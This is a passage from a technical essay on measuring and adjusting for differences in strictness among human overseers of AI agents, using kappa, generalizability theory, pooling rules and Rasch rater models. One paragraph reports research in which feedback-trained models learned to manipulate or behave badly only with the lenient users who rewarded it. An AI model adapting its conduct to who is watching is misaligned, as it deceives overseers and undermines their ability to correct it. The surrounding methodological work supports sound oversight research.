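The tetrachoric correlation estimates how closely two overseers' impressions match, using only their yes-or-no decisions. According to Stata's *tetrachoric*, a manual page for the statistics program, it assumes that the two sets of impressions jointly follow a normal distribution and that each person says yes above a threshold. The calculation for the strict and middling overseers goes as follows:

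1. Convert each intervention rate into a threshold. A rate of 50% gives 0, and a rate of 15.9% gives 1.
2. Work out how often both would intervene for each possible correlation. It would be 7.9% of cases if their impressions were unrelated and 15.9% if they were identical.
3. Choose the correlation that matches the data. Both intervened in 15.9% of cases, so the correlation is 1.

The result is 1 for the other two pairs as well. If each overseer's judgment has noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the true correlation between any two sets of impressions is 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 0.8, whatever their thresholds. Kappa would be 0.34 for the strict and middling overseers, 0.25 for the middling and lenient, and 0.07 for the strict and lenient. For two overseers who both had a threshold of 1, kappa would be 0.55. A developer who reports the tetrachoric correlation alongside the two thresholds can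 see whether a low kappa comes from noise or from a difference in severity.

The method has weaknesses. A single two-by-two table cannot show whether the impressions follow a normal distribution, because the model can fit any such table exactly. The web page *Correlation Coefficients* quotes the psychometrician Jum Nunnally's warning that the estimate can be off by more than 0.20 when the distribution isn't normal. If a cell is empty, the software described in Personality Project's *tetrachoric* replaces the 0 with 0.5, which would lower the estimate for the strict and middling overseers from 1 to roughly 0.9. The method would also give a perfect score to the three overseers who misread the script, because they all made the same mistake.

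### Generalizability theory

Developers also need to know how many overseers should judge each case. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues introduced in 1963, answers this by dividing the variation in ratings among its sources. It works best with graded ratings, so suppose that overseers now rate how bad each case looks instead of only stopping it or letting it pass. Each rating is then

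overall average + case + overseer + overseer's reaction to this case + occasion.

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use different names for the same sources of error in their book *Noise* (2021). Level noise is the variation in judges' average severity. Pattern noise is the variation in how judges react to particular cases, which corresponds to the interaction between overseers and cases in generalizability theory. In the book, pattern noise includes occasion noise, the variation when the same judge sees the same case again.

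In the running example, cases have a variance of 1. The three overseers' severities are +1, 0 and −1, which also have a variance of 1 if we treat them as a sample from a larger pool. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, so its variance is 0.25. We can suppose that 0.15 of this is stable and 0.10 changes from one occasion to the next.

| Source | Example | Name in *Noise* | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
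| Cases | Deleting a database is worse than renaming a file | (not noise) | 1 |
| Overseers | The strict overseer rates everything higher | Level noise | 1 |
| Overseer and case together | One overseer is unusually worried about deletions | Stable pattern noise | 0.15 |
| Occasions | An overseer rates the same command differently after lunch | Occasion noise | 0.10 |

To separate the last two rows in real data, a developer must show some cases to the same overseer twice. With only one rating per overseer and case, the developer knows only the sum of the two rows.

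If n overseers each rate every case once and the developer averages their ratings, the theory offers two measures of reliability:

relative coefficient = 1 / (1 + 0.25 / n)

absolute coefficient = 1 / (1 + 1.25 / n).

The 1 in each formula is the variance of the cases. The relative coefficient excludes severity, because a strict overseer who adds the same amount to every rating doesn't change the order of the cases. The absolute coefficient includes severity as error.

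| Overseers per case | Relative coefficient | Absolute coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

A developer who wants a reliability of at least 0.9 needs three overseers per case by the relative coefficient and twelve by the absolute one. The relative coefficient for one overseer, 0.80, equals the tetrachoric correlation between two noisy overseers because both measure how similarly overseers order the cases.

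The relative coefficient is appropriate only if the same overseers rate every case and the developer only wants to rank the cases. If a rating above some fixed limit blocks a release, how strict each overseer is matters. It also matters if different overseers rate different cases, because a mild case can then rank above a worse one just because a strict overseer rated it. Intervention records nearly always come from different overseers rating different cases, so the absolute coefficient is the safer guide.

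The gap between three and twelve is large because the three overseers differ so much in severity. In the PACES exam, the variance of examiners' severity was only about a seventh of the variance of candidates' ability. Kishore's simulated human raters had variances of 0.871 for the texts, 0.145 for severity and 0.391 for everything else. With those figures, a reliability of 0.9 requires five raters by the relative coefficient and six by the absolute one. Estimates of severity variance from a handful of raters are also very imprecise. Kishore's estimate for the three language models was 0.077, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

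### Asking again or asking someone else

Asking the same overseer twice reduces only the occasion noise. In the running example, it would raise the relative coefficient from 0.80 to 0.83, whereas asking a second overseer would raise it to 0.89.

This matters for AI reviewers because it is easy to run the same model again. In Kishore's simulation, repeated runs of one model with one prompt agreed almost perfectly, with a median alpha of 0.93. But the relative coefficient for a single run was 0.74 once differences between models and prompts counted as error. Five runs raised it to 0.78, while one run from each of three models raised it to 0.87. Replacing people with models may therefore replace one kind of noise with another. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) compares human and AI raters of essays. The AI raters differed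 from one another less than the human raters did in average severity, but more in their severity on particular essays and tasks.

### How many ratings AI evaluations need

Recent evaluations have needed more raters per item than the usual handful. *PainterBench* (2026) asks people to rate drawings made by language models, and aims for a reliability of at least 0.75 with severity counted as error. If ρ is the expected correlation between two ratings of a drawing by different people, the number of raters needed is

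3 × (1 − ρ) / ρ, rounded up.

In an earlier collection of drawings, ρ was 0.39, which would require five raters. The benchmark collects 12 ratings per drawing because its designers planned for the low end of their estimates of ρ. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study had an overall intraclass correlation of 0.269, for which the same formula gives nine raters. The study had three, and the reliability of their average was only 0.525. For the scale on the AI's limits, the formula gives 32 raters.

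These calculations apply to measuring individual cases. A developer who only wants to know which of two systems is better can use less precise ratings of each case, because errors partly cancel out over many cases. The developer then has to decide how to divide a fixed budget between more cases and more raters per case.

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) used response patterns from five datasets to simulate two models, one whose answers followed the same distribution as people's and a worse one with added noise. They then looked for the smallest number of ratings that would reveal the difference. One of the datasets, DICES, contains 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people rated for safety. With its patterns, 1,000 ratings were enough when the models were compared with the majority vote, and one rater per conversation worked best. When the comparison used the full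 spread of opinions, 500 ratings were enough, with 80 raters per conversation. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few.

However, 500 ratings at 80 per conversation cover only about six conversations. That can be enough in a simulation that draws every conversation from the same simple distribution, but from six real conversations a developer would learn very little about an agent that does many kinds of work.

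A larger problem is that the simulation treats every rating as independent. In practice, one person usually rates many items, and a strict person rates all of them too high. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) also assume independent ratings in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, and list this as a limitation. They found that a test with 1,000 items needs at least 25 raters per item when it measures the average error of a model's ratings.

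The running example shows how much this matters. Suppose 20 overseers from a pool with a severity variance of 1 each rate 50 of an agent's cases. The standard error of the agent's average rating, which is the typical size of its error, is

√(1/20 + 1.25/1,000) = 0.23.

Someone who treated the 1,000 ratings as independent would calculate a standard error of √(2.25/1,000), or 0.05, and be far too confident. Adding more cases would barely reduce the error, because nearly all of it comes from the severity of the 20 overseers. The developer would need more overseers, or an estimate of each one's severity.

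Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, dropped the assumption that ratings are independent. They built artificial datasets by repeatedly sampling items and raters from real ones. Some samples tracked each rater across items, while others chose raters afresh for every item. Differences between models were harder to detect when the samples tracked raters.

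| Dataset and measure | Raters chosen afresh for each item | Raters followed across items |
|---|---|---|
| DICES, average error | 1,000 ratings, 40 per item | 1,000 ratings, 100 per item |
| Toxic comments, average error | 500 ratings, 9 per item | 1,000 ratings, 20 per item |
| Toxic comments, majority vote | 500 ratings, 1 per item | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item |

In these tests, the worse model had 30% of its responses randomly altered. With 20% altered, even 50,000 ratings were not enough to detect the difference by majority vote on DICES when the simulation followed the raters. Differences between successive versions of an AI system may well be smaller than that.

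The exact numbers of raters are less certain than the general result. The dataset of toxic comments has only five ratings per comment, so a simulated panel of 20 includes the same people several times. The researchers also had few datasets to choose from, because most public ones omit the identifiers that show which ratings came from the same person. A developer who keeps intervention records can avoid this problem by storing the overseer's identifier with every case, including those where the overseer did nothing.

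## How pooling unadjusted corrections distorts the signal

A developer who doesn't record which overseer made each intervention has to treat them all alike. This distorts the pooled signal in several ways, and collecting more data fixes only some of them.

### The pooling rule sets the threshold

Suppose the strict, middling and lenient overseers judge the same cases without error, and the developer wants one verdict per case. If one objection is enough to mark a case as bad, the developer marks 50% of cases, because the strict overseer objects to that many. A majority vote marks 15.9%, the middling overseer's rate. A rule that requires all three to object marks 2.3%, the lenient overseer's rate. Each rule applies one overseer's threshold and ignores the other two.

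The result of a majority vote depends on who is on the panel. If a second lenient overseer replaced the middling one, the majority would mark only 2.3% of cases. The one-objection rule tends to become stricter as the panel grows, since each new member may have a lower threshold than all the existing members.

*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which presents a method for restoring safe behaviour in modified language models, compares several ways of combining the votes of three AI judges. Under one rule, a model got credit for refusing a harmful request if any judge thought it had refused. For the smallest models, this rule made the method look more effective than a majority vote did, although the judges' votes were identical.

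Majority votes also discard dissenting judgments. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that most demographic groups considered some material unsafe that the majority had labelled safe. Training a system on the majority's labels would leave those objections out.

A majority can also be a poor choice when all overseers have the same threshold. *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* (Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues, 2019) shows that a large panel makes reliable decisions only if the share of votes it needs lies between its members' false-alarm rate and their hit rate. For example, the lenient overseer with a d′ of 2 catches 50% of bad cases and stops 2.3% of acceptable ones. If 12 such overseers make independent errors, a majority of seven catches only 39% of bad cases, fewer than one of them would catch alone.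 Requiring three votes catches 98% and stops 0.2% of acceptable cases.

### Strict overseers supply most of the corrections

Some training methods use only the cases in which an overseer intervened. If the three overseers each watch 1,000 cases, they make 682 corrections in total. The strict overseer makes 500 of these (73%), the middling one 159 (23%) and the lenient one 23 (3%). Half of all the corrections concern cases with a seriousness between 0 and 1, which only the strict overseer would have stopped.

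A system trained on this dataset learns mainly from one of the three overseers, the strict one. That overseer may be right about where harm begins, but the developer never decided to favor their judgment. Corrections also reflect the habits of whoever makes them. If the strict overseer writes short e-mails, an assistant trained on everyone's edits will learn to do the same.

Guo and colleagues excluded the Hands-off group even from the data for their general model of when web users intervene, so the model learned nothing from the people most content to let the agent work. They also suggest that for users who give little feedback, a developer could use a model trained on people who intervene often. This makes sense if the two groups agree about what counts as a mistake and differ only in how much data they supply. If the people who intervene often are stricter, the agent would interrupt the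 lenient users too often.

### A worse agent can look better

Suppose the strict overseer watches an agent whose cases have an average seriousness of 0, and the lenient overseer watches a worse agent with an average of 0.5. The strict overseer stops 50% of the better agent's cases, and the lenient overseer stops 6.7% of the worse agent's. A developer who compared these rates would choose the worse agent.

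A less lopsided assignment can also distort the signal. In the next table, both overseers watch both agents, but the strict overseer handles two thirds of the better agent's cases and one third of the worse agent's.

| | Better agent | Worse agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped by the strict overseer | 50% | 69.1% |
| Stopped by the lenient overseer | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| Pooled intervention rate | 34.1% | 27.5% |

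Each overseer stops the worse agent more often, yet its pooled rate is lower. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

Excluding judges to prevent favouritism can create the same problem. *CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) discusses evaluations in which AI models judge other AI models. Since a model may favour others from its own family, evaluators often remove any judge related to the system under test. Different systems then face different panels. If the three overseers were AI judges, a system related to the strict one would face only the other two and get an average intervention rate of 9%, while an equally good system related to the lenient one would get 33%.

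The set of overseers may also change over time. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches between March and August 2026. Reviewer A worked alone until 21 May, when reviewer B joined and began scoring roughly half of each batch. On the same batches, B's scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations below A's.

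The raw scores showed almost no improvement over the whole period, with a trend of 0.002 standard deviations a month. After adjustment for the reviewers, the trend was 0.102. Zhang and Esposito explain the gap with an equation:

change in average score = change in the agent + effect of the change in reviewers + sampling error.

A change in reviewers shifts the raw average by the sum, over all reviewers, of the change in each reviewer's share of the work multiplied by how far that reviewer's scores differ from A's. Reviewer B, whose scores are 0.79 lower than A's, scored none of the 9 May batch but 43% of the 10 August batch, which lowered the average by 0.43 × 0.79, or 0.34. The agent's adjusted score rose by 0.48 between those dates, but the raw average rose by only 0.13.

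B was stricter than A overall, especially on judgments of degree, such as whether a pause was too long, but B reported fewer critical failures. B's arrival therefore hid an improvement in the main score and exaggerated the fall in critical failures, which was 1.2 percentage points a month in the raw data and 0.8 after adjustment.

The adjusted trend could partly reflect a change in the interviews, since the mix of jobs and the ways applicants arrived both shifted during the study. But A's scores alone also show the agent improving, and support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues.

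### Averaging flattens the signal

Even if every overseer sees the same mix of cases, their average response changes less sharply with seriousness than any single overseer's response does near that overseer's threshold. The table uses the earlier noise of 0.5.

| Seriousness of the case | Strict | Middling | Lenient | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84% | 16% | 0.1% | 33% |
| 1.5 | 99.9% | 84% | 16% | 67% |
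| 2.5 | 100% | 99.9% | 84% | 95% |

When seriousness rises from 0.5 to 1.5, the chance of intervening rises from 16% to 84% for the overseer with the middle threshold, but only from 33% to 67% on average across all overseers. A single overseer with noise of about 1.16 would intervene at the same rates as that average, so a developer who didn't know the thresholds differed would conclude that people's judgment was more than twice as noisy as it is.

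If thresholds in a large pool of overseers follow a bell curve with standard deviation τ (tau), and everyone has noise σ, then

pooled intervention rate = Φ((s − average threshold) / √(σ² + τ²)).

Differences in threshold thus have the same effect on the pooled rate as extra noise.

Medical researchers face this problem when they pool patients from many hospitals. *Hospital-level associations with 30-day patient mortality after cardiac surgery* explains that an averaged model describes the whole patient population rather than the patients of a typical hospital. *Use of a health information exchange system* notes that the averaged effect of a risk factor is generally smaller than its effect on an individual.

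A range of thresholds can also be useful. Between 1.5 and 2.5, the overseers' average rate rises by 28 percentage points, but the middling overseer's rises by only 16 because that overseer already stops most of these cases. The lenient overseer's decisions help distinguish bad cases from very bad ones. A developer who knows who made each decision can use this information without mistaking differences in threshold for noise.

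### What a reward model learns when it does not know who judged

A reward model's input usually includes the case but not the overseer's identity. According to *PEBS* (2026), a model trained this way fits an average rater who matches no actual person.

The average can also differ from one kind of case to another. Suppose the lenient overseer handles all database commands and the strict overseer handles all e-mails. The lenient overseer stops only 16% of database commands with a seriousness of 1.5, while the strict overseer stops 84% of e-mails with a seriousness of 0.5. A reward model trained on these decisions would learn to rate the e-mails as much worse than the commands.

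Many developers train reward models on comparisons instead. A person sees two responses and chooses the better one, and the model learns a score u for each response. The usual Bradley–Terry model assumes that

P(a is preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(u(b) − u(a))).

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies hidden context, which is anything that affects people's choices but that the model can't see, such as who made the judgment. It proves that with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the learned scores rank the options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores an option by how often people prefer it to the other options, on average.

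Suppose five overseers compare three ways for a coding agent to free up disk space: deleting an old folder immediately, moving it to the recycle bin, or stopping to ask. Three of them like speed and prefer the options in that order. The other two prefer the bin, then asking, then immediate deletion.

| Option | Preferred to deleting | Preferred to the bin | Preferred to asking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
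| Delete at once | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Move to the bin | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Stop and ask | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model would rank the bin first, although a majority prefers deletion to either alternative. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known weakness of the Borda count, but the result seems fortunate here because nobody ranks the bin last.

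The result also depends on which options the developer includes. Without "stop and ask", deletion would have won by 60% to 40%, so an option that nobody ranked first decided the outcome. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of this research, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof of the Borda result and warn that near-duplicate options can change the scores too. This matters for language models, which often produce many versions of the same answer. They also point out that many developers replace the individual votes with the majority's choice before training. The model then ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win (the Copeland rule), which would put deletion first again.

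The Borda count also doesn't measure how strongly people prefer one option to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises college applicants. Most of its users are well off and would slightly rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the US. The few who need a grant would benefit greatly from hearing about it, but the reward model learns to favor answers that leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, the ranking will match the options' average value to people. In general, though, no method can recover that average from comparisons alone, however many there are.

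Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons of chatbot responses. Raters judged helpfulness in half of the comparisons and harmlessness in the other half. The models were then tested on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on harmlessness scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7% of the prompts, the one trained only on helpfulness for 52.4%, and the one trained on both for 25.1%. The hidden context here was which instruction the raters had followed, but strict and lenient overseers who interpret the same instruction differently could create a similar mixture.

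A system that can infer who is watching may also learn to behave differently for lenient overseers. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained on simulated feedback could learn to behave badly only with the users who rewarded doing so, even if these were just 2% of users.

### Do comparisons avoid the problem?

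Developers could ask overseers which of two cases is worse, rather than whether to stop each one. Examiners have used this method to avoid differences in how severely they mark. Whitehouse and Pollitt argue in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement* that it doesn't matter where a judge would place two pieces of work on a scale, as long as the judge can see the difference between them and all judges share the same criteria. Louis Thurstone, the psychologist who developed the theory behind the method, used it to measure the seriousness of crimes, among other things, according to *Paired comparison methods* (2007).

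The argument is correct for a constant difference in severity, which doesn't affect how an overseer orders two cases. In the threshold model,

P(overseer j judges case a worse than case b) = Φ((sₐ − s_b) / (σⱼ√2)),

which doesn't contain cⱼ. If one case has a seriousness of 1.5 and the other 0.5, all three overseers have a 92% chance of choosing correctly.

But the noise σⱼ is still in the formula, so differences in overseers' discernment don't cancel. An overseer with a noise of 2 would be right only 64% of the time. If such overseers mostly compare database commands, the differences between those commands will look smaller than they are. Some models therefore estimate how precise each person is. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes several that give less weight to people whose choices are nearly random.

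Differential severity doesn't cancel out either. If the middling overseer's threshold is again 0.5 for deletions and 1.5 for requests to outside websites, they might judge a deletion worse than an equally serious request 92% of the time.

An overseer's severity, even if constant, cancels out of a comparison only if the same person judges both cases. Comparisons built from existing records can therefore mislead if a developer assumes that any action someone stopped was worse than any action someone let through. The strict overseer stops a case at 0.5 with a probability of 84%, and the lenient overseer lets a case at 1.5 through with the same probability. If the strict overseer judges the first case and the lenient overseer judges the second, there is a 71% chance that the milder case will look worse.

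Pairing a user's edited text with the original draft means the same person judges both versions. But a lenient user who changes nothing supplies no pair, so strict users still dominate the data.

The most important limitation of ranking actions by severity is that an overseer has to decide whether to stop a particular action. A developer may know that deleting a folder is worse than renaming it, but someone still has to choose the threshold that determines whether the agent can do either without permission.

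*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares the ratings of 33 AI judges with workers' ratings on a nine-point scale. One judge's average score was only 0.12 points above the workers' average, but it accepted 78.4% of responses, while the workers accepted 61.1%. Its scores varied less than theirs, and many were close to the cut-off. Correcting a judge's average severity would therefore not guarantee the right number of interventions.

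### What random assignment and more overseers can fix

Random assignment keeps differences between overseers from being mistaken for differences between agents, at least on average. If each of the three overseers gets a random third of each agent's cases, the pooled rate is 23% for the better agent and 36% for the worse one. If each agent has a separate group of overseers, the groups also need to be large. Suppose a developer randomly divides overseers between the two agents, and the standard deviation of the overseers' severity is 1. Even with unlimited cases, the worse agent would get the better average rating 27% of the time with three overseers per agent, and 6% of the time with 20.

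Judges can disagree considerably and still detect large differences between systems. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares the preferences of crowdworkers and experts who judged the same responses. The two groups often disagreed about individual responses but ranked the six AI models identically. With ten models to rank, the same amount of disagreement would have a 0.86 probability of changing the order.

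Neither remedy changes the threshold that a pooling rule implies or sharpens a flattened signal. Under random assignment, the strict overseer would still supply 73% of the corrections. Adding more people can even make a reward model slightly worse. In *PrefMoE* (2026), two existing methods performed modestly worse when the number of annotators rose from 10 to 100 while the total number of comparisons stayed the same. The larger group had more varied preferences, which the models still had to fit with a single set of scores.

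## Estimating severity and seriousness together: rater models

Random assignment and larger panels leave each overseer's threshold mixed into the signal. With a rater model, a developer can estimate the thresholds and remove their effect from the signal. The most widely used rater model is the many-facet Rasch model, which extends a formula that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. A facet is anything that systematically affects a judgment, such as the case, the overseer or the criterion.

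### The binary model

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A chance of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a chance of 73% has odds of about 2.7 and log-odds of 1. In Rasch's original model, which Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* sets out, the log-odds that a person gets a test question right equal the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. For interventions, the seriousness of case n takes the place of ability and the threshold of overseer j takes the place of difficulty:

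log-odds that overseer j intervenes in case n = sₙ − cⱼ.

Turned back into a probability, this is

P(overseer j intervenes in case n) = logistic(sₙ − cⱼ), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If the overseers' thresholds are 0, 1 and 2 in log-odds units, the strict overseer has a 73% chance of stopping a case of seriousness 1, the middle overseer 50% and the lenient overseer 27%.

The logistic curve has almost the same shape as Φ but uses different units. With a noise standard deviation of 0.5, as in the earlier examples, thresholds of 0, 1 and 2 would be spaced about 3.4 log-odds apart. Overseers whose thresholds are only 1 log-odds apart are therefore much noisier relative to the differences between their thresholds.

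### Fitting a small table

Suppose the three overseers judge the same eight cases, A to H.

| Overseer | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | Stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | stop | stop | – | – | stop | stop | stop | stop | 6 |
| Middling | – | – | stop | stop | stop | stop | – | – | 4 |
| Lenient | – | – | – | – | – | – | stop | stop | 2 |
| Stops per case | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 |

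The developer has only this table. Adding the same amount to every threshold and every case would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so the developer must fix one point on the scale, here by setting the middling overseer's threshold to 1. The fitting then alternates between cases and overseers:

1. Pretend that all three thresholds are 1. Cases A to D each drew one stop from three overseers, so each overseer's chance of stopping them should be one third. That means log-odds of −0.69 and a seriousness of 0.31. By the same reasoning, cases E to H get 1.69.
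2. Keep those values and adjust the overseers. The strict overseer made six stops. With a threshold of −0.22, this overseer would have a 63% chance of stopping each of A to D and an 87% chance of stopping each of E to H, which adds up to six. The lenient overseer's threshold becomes 2.22.
3. Keep the new thresholds and adjust the cases. A to D move to 0.14 and E to H to 1.86.
4. Repeat until the numbers stop changing.

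The thresholds settle at −0.29, 1 and 2.29 within four rounds. The expected number of stops then matches the observed number for every case and overseer. The program Facets also finishes at this point, according to Winsteps.

With only three judgments per case, this method exaggerates the distances between overseers. Conditional maximum likelihood avoids the problem by using only the record of who made the stops in each case, without estimating how serious the case was. It puts the thresholds at 0.17, 1 and 1.83. The strict and lenient overseers are therefore each 0.83 from the middling one, but the standard error of each distance is nearly 1, so eight cases are too few to show that the overseers differ.

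Cases A and C get the same estimate, although the strict overseer stopped A and the middling overseer stopped C. A stop by the middling overseer is stronger evidence of harm than a stop by the strict one, but the strict overseer also let C pass, and in this model that exactly offsets the extra weight of the middling overseer's stop. So if every overseer judges every case, the model ranks the cases the same way as a simple count of stops.

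The ranking changes when overseers judge different cases. Suppose only the strict and middling overseers judge case I, only the middling and lenient overseers judge case J, and one overseer intervenes in each case. Both cases then have an intervention rate of 50%. With thresholds of 0.17, 1 and 1.83 for the strict, middling and lenient overseers, the model estimates the seriousness of case I at 0.58 and case J at 1.42. The model uses only the judgments that were made, so it requires no assumption about what the absent overseer would have done.

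Facets' users had a similar need. In 2009, Winsteps counted about 500 serious uses of the program, mostly in medicine, where examiners act as independent experts, cases reach them irregularly and a single pass or fail decision matters a great deal. People who supervise AI agents work under much the same conditions.

### Graded responses and several criteria

An overseer can often do something milder than stopping the system, such as correcting its output. They may also judge a case on several criteria, such as the risk of losing data and the risk of exposing it. The full many-facet model covers both. Let the possible responses be 0 (let it pass), 1 (correct it) and 2 (stop it). Then

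log of (chance of response k / chance of response k − 1) = sₙ − dᵢ − cⱼ − tₖ.

Here dᵢ is higher for a criterion on which cases seldom provoke a response, and tₖ is the extra step needed to reach response k. With a single criterion (d = 0), t₁ = −1 and t₂ = 1, the model gives these chances for a case at 1:

| Overseer | Lets it pass | Corrects it | Stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (threshold 0) | 6% | 47% | 47% |
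| Middling (threshold 1) | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| Lenient (threshold 2) | 47% | 47% | 6% |

Eckes's guide for the Council of Europe fits a model of this form to the German essays. Although the 18 raters were extensively trained, their severities spanned 4.64 log-odds, almost a third of the range of the candidates' proficiency. Rater 12 and Rater 15 look equally strict, with average marks of 3.61 and 3.58, but Rater 12 had marked weaker essays. After adjusting for this, the model estimates that Rater 12 would give an average candidate 3.94 and Rater 15 would give 3.32.

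Eckes calls these adjusted figures fair averages. A candidate's fair average is the mark they would have got from a rater of average severity. A developer could similarly calculate a fair intervention rate for an AI agent, which is how often an overseer of average severity would have stepped in.

### Overseers who differ in more than one way

The model so far gives each overseer one number, which is too few if overseers use the graded responses differently. One overseer may correct nearly everything and almost never stop the agent, while another either stops it or does nothing. Giving each overseer their own steps, tⱼₖ instead of tₖ, allows for this. *When Cut Scores Impact Human Ratings* finds that when raters' severity differs from one category boundary to another, ignoring these differences also biases the estimates of their overall severity.

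Overseers also differ in discernment, which a slope aⱼ can represent:

log-odds that overseer j intervenes in case n = aⱼ × (sₙ − cⱼ).

A larger slope corresponds to less noise. Suppose two overseers both have a threshold of 1, but one has a slope of 2 and the other a slope of 0.5. The first stops 12% of cases at 0 and 88% of cases at 2, while the second stops 38% and 62%. The second is stricter on mild cases and more lenient on grave ones, so neither is stricter overall. Unequal slopes would also break the tie between cases A and C, because the model gives more weight to the more discerning overseer.

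Researchers in the Rasch tradition leave slopes out on purpose. They want the comparison between two overseers to come out the same whichever cases the two have judged, and they treat a poor fit as information about the raters rather than as a reason to loosen the model. To find poor fits, they compare each decision with the model's prediction. If p is the predicted chance of a stop and y is 1 for a stop and 0 otherwise, the measure of surprise is

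(y − p)² / (p × (1 − p)).

Its expected value is 1. If the strict overseer lets through a case that the model gave a 98% chance of being stopped, the value for that decision is 49. An overseer with several such lapses may not have been reading, and the developer could look at those cases first.

Uto and Ueno, in *A generalized many-facet Rasch model and its Bayesian estimation*, take the opposite approach and give each rater a severity, a slope and a set of steps. They simulated ten raters, some of whom were inconsistent and overused a few categories. With six such raters, their model's typical error in estimating abilities was 0.21, compared with 0.29 for a model with personal steps but no slopes. With two such raters, the errors were 0.15 and 0.19.

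Uto and Ueno also asked ten students to mark essays in prescribed ways. The model correctly identified the two students told to be strict and the one told to be lenient. Three others had to grade each essay within 15 seconds, which Uto and Ueno expected to make them inconsistent, but their estimated consistency was not low. A slope may therefore not show when an overseer is rushing.

Severity can also change over time. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that common rater models assume that a rater is equally severe with everyone and that the order of the ratings doesn't matter. Anthropic's testers, who blocked fewer dangerous commands later in a session, would violate the second assumption. A simple remedy is to give each overseer a separate threshold for each week, or each stretch of a session, and assume that the threshold changes only slightly between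 consecutive periods.

Uto and Ueno note that adding parameters to a rater model improves the estimates only if the better fit outweighs the loss of data per parameter. A company with a few dozen interventions per overseer can hardly estimate more than one threshold for each overseer.

### Overseers with few cases

Sometimes even one threshold per overseer is impossible to estimate. The Hands-off users in Guo and colleagues' study never intervened, and the basic model can't fit a finite threshold to someone with no interventions. It also can't fit a finite seriousness to a case that nobody stops, and most of what an agent does falls into that group.

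Statisticians deal with this by pulling uncertain estimates towards the group average, which they call shrinkage. If the thresholds in the group have variance τ², and the overseer's own estimate has sampling variance V, then

shrunken threshold = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × group average, where w = τ² / (τ² + V).

Suppose the group average is 1 and τ² is 1. From a few cases, we estimate a new overseer's threshold at 3, with a variance V of 1. Then w is 0.5 and the shrunken threshold is 2. With ten times as many cases, V would fall to about 0.1 and the shrunken threshold would be about 2.8. An overseer who has never intervened has no estimate of their own to shrink, but a model that assumes from the start that thresholds follow a bell curve still gives a finite estimate, which is high and very uncertain.

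*PEBS* tests shrinkage on 1,394 people who rated chatbot responses from 0 to 100. A reward model scores each response, and a straight line for each person converts that score into their expected rating. The line's height shows how generous the person is, and its slope shows how widely they spread their ratings.

| How the lines were fitted | Typical error in predicting a person's new ratings |
|---|---|
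| No conversion | 27.1 |
| One line for everyone | 25.5 |
| A separate line for each person | 23.7 |
| Separate lines, shrunk towards the average | 23.3 |

Most of the improvement over a single shared line comes from treating people separately, and shrinkage adds a little. On a collection of harm ratings, which are closer to judgments of seriousness, the total improvement was similar, at about 10%.

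The social network X already uses a rater model with a leniency term on a large scale. In its Community Notes programme, users write notes that add context to posts, and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. The core of the published algorithm predicts each rating as

overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

The algorithm estimates all of these terms together, with a penalty that shrinks them towards zero. A rater who finds nearly everything helpful gets a high leniency term, so their praise does little to raise any particular note's helpfulness term. The viewpoint term accounts for ratings that reflect shared politics. X then decides whether to show a note mainly by its helpfulness term, which is the part of its ratings that leniency and shared politics don't explain. Community Notes shows that such a model can run continuously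 on ratings from people who choose what to judge. However, those people rate finished texts, and nobody has to act before harm occurs.

### Models that do not start from a scale of seriousness

Rasch models place every case on a continuous scale. The Dawid–Skene model, published by Philip Dawid and Allan Skene in 1979, instead assumes that each case belongs to one of a few categories, such as bad or acceptable. Each judge has an error table that gives the chance of each verdict for each true category. With two categories, the table reduces to a hit rate and a false-alarm rate.

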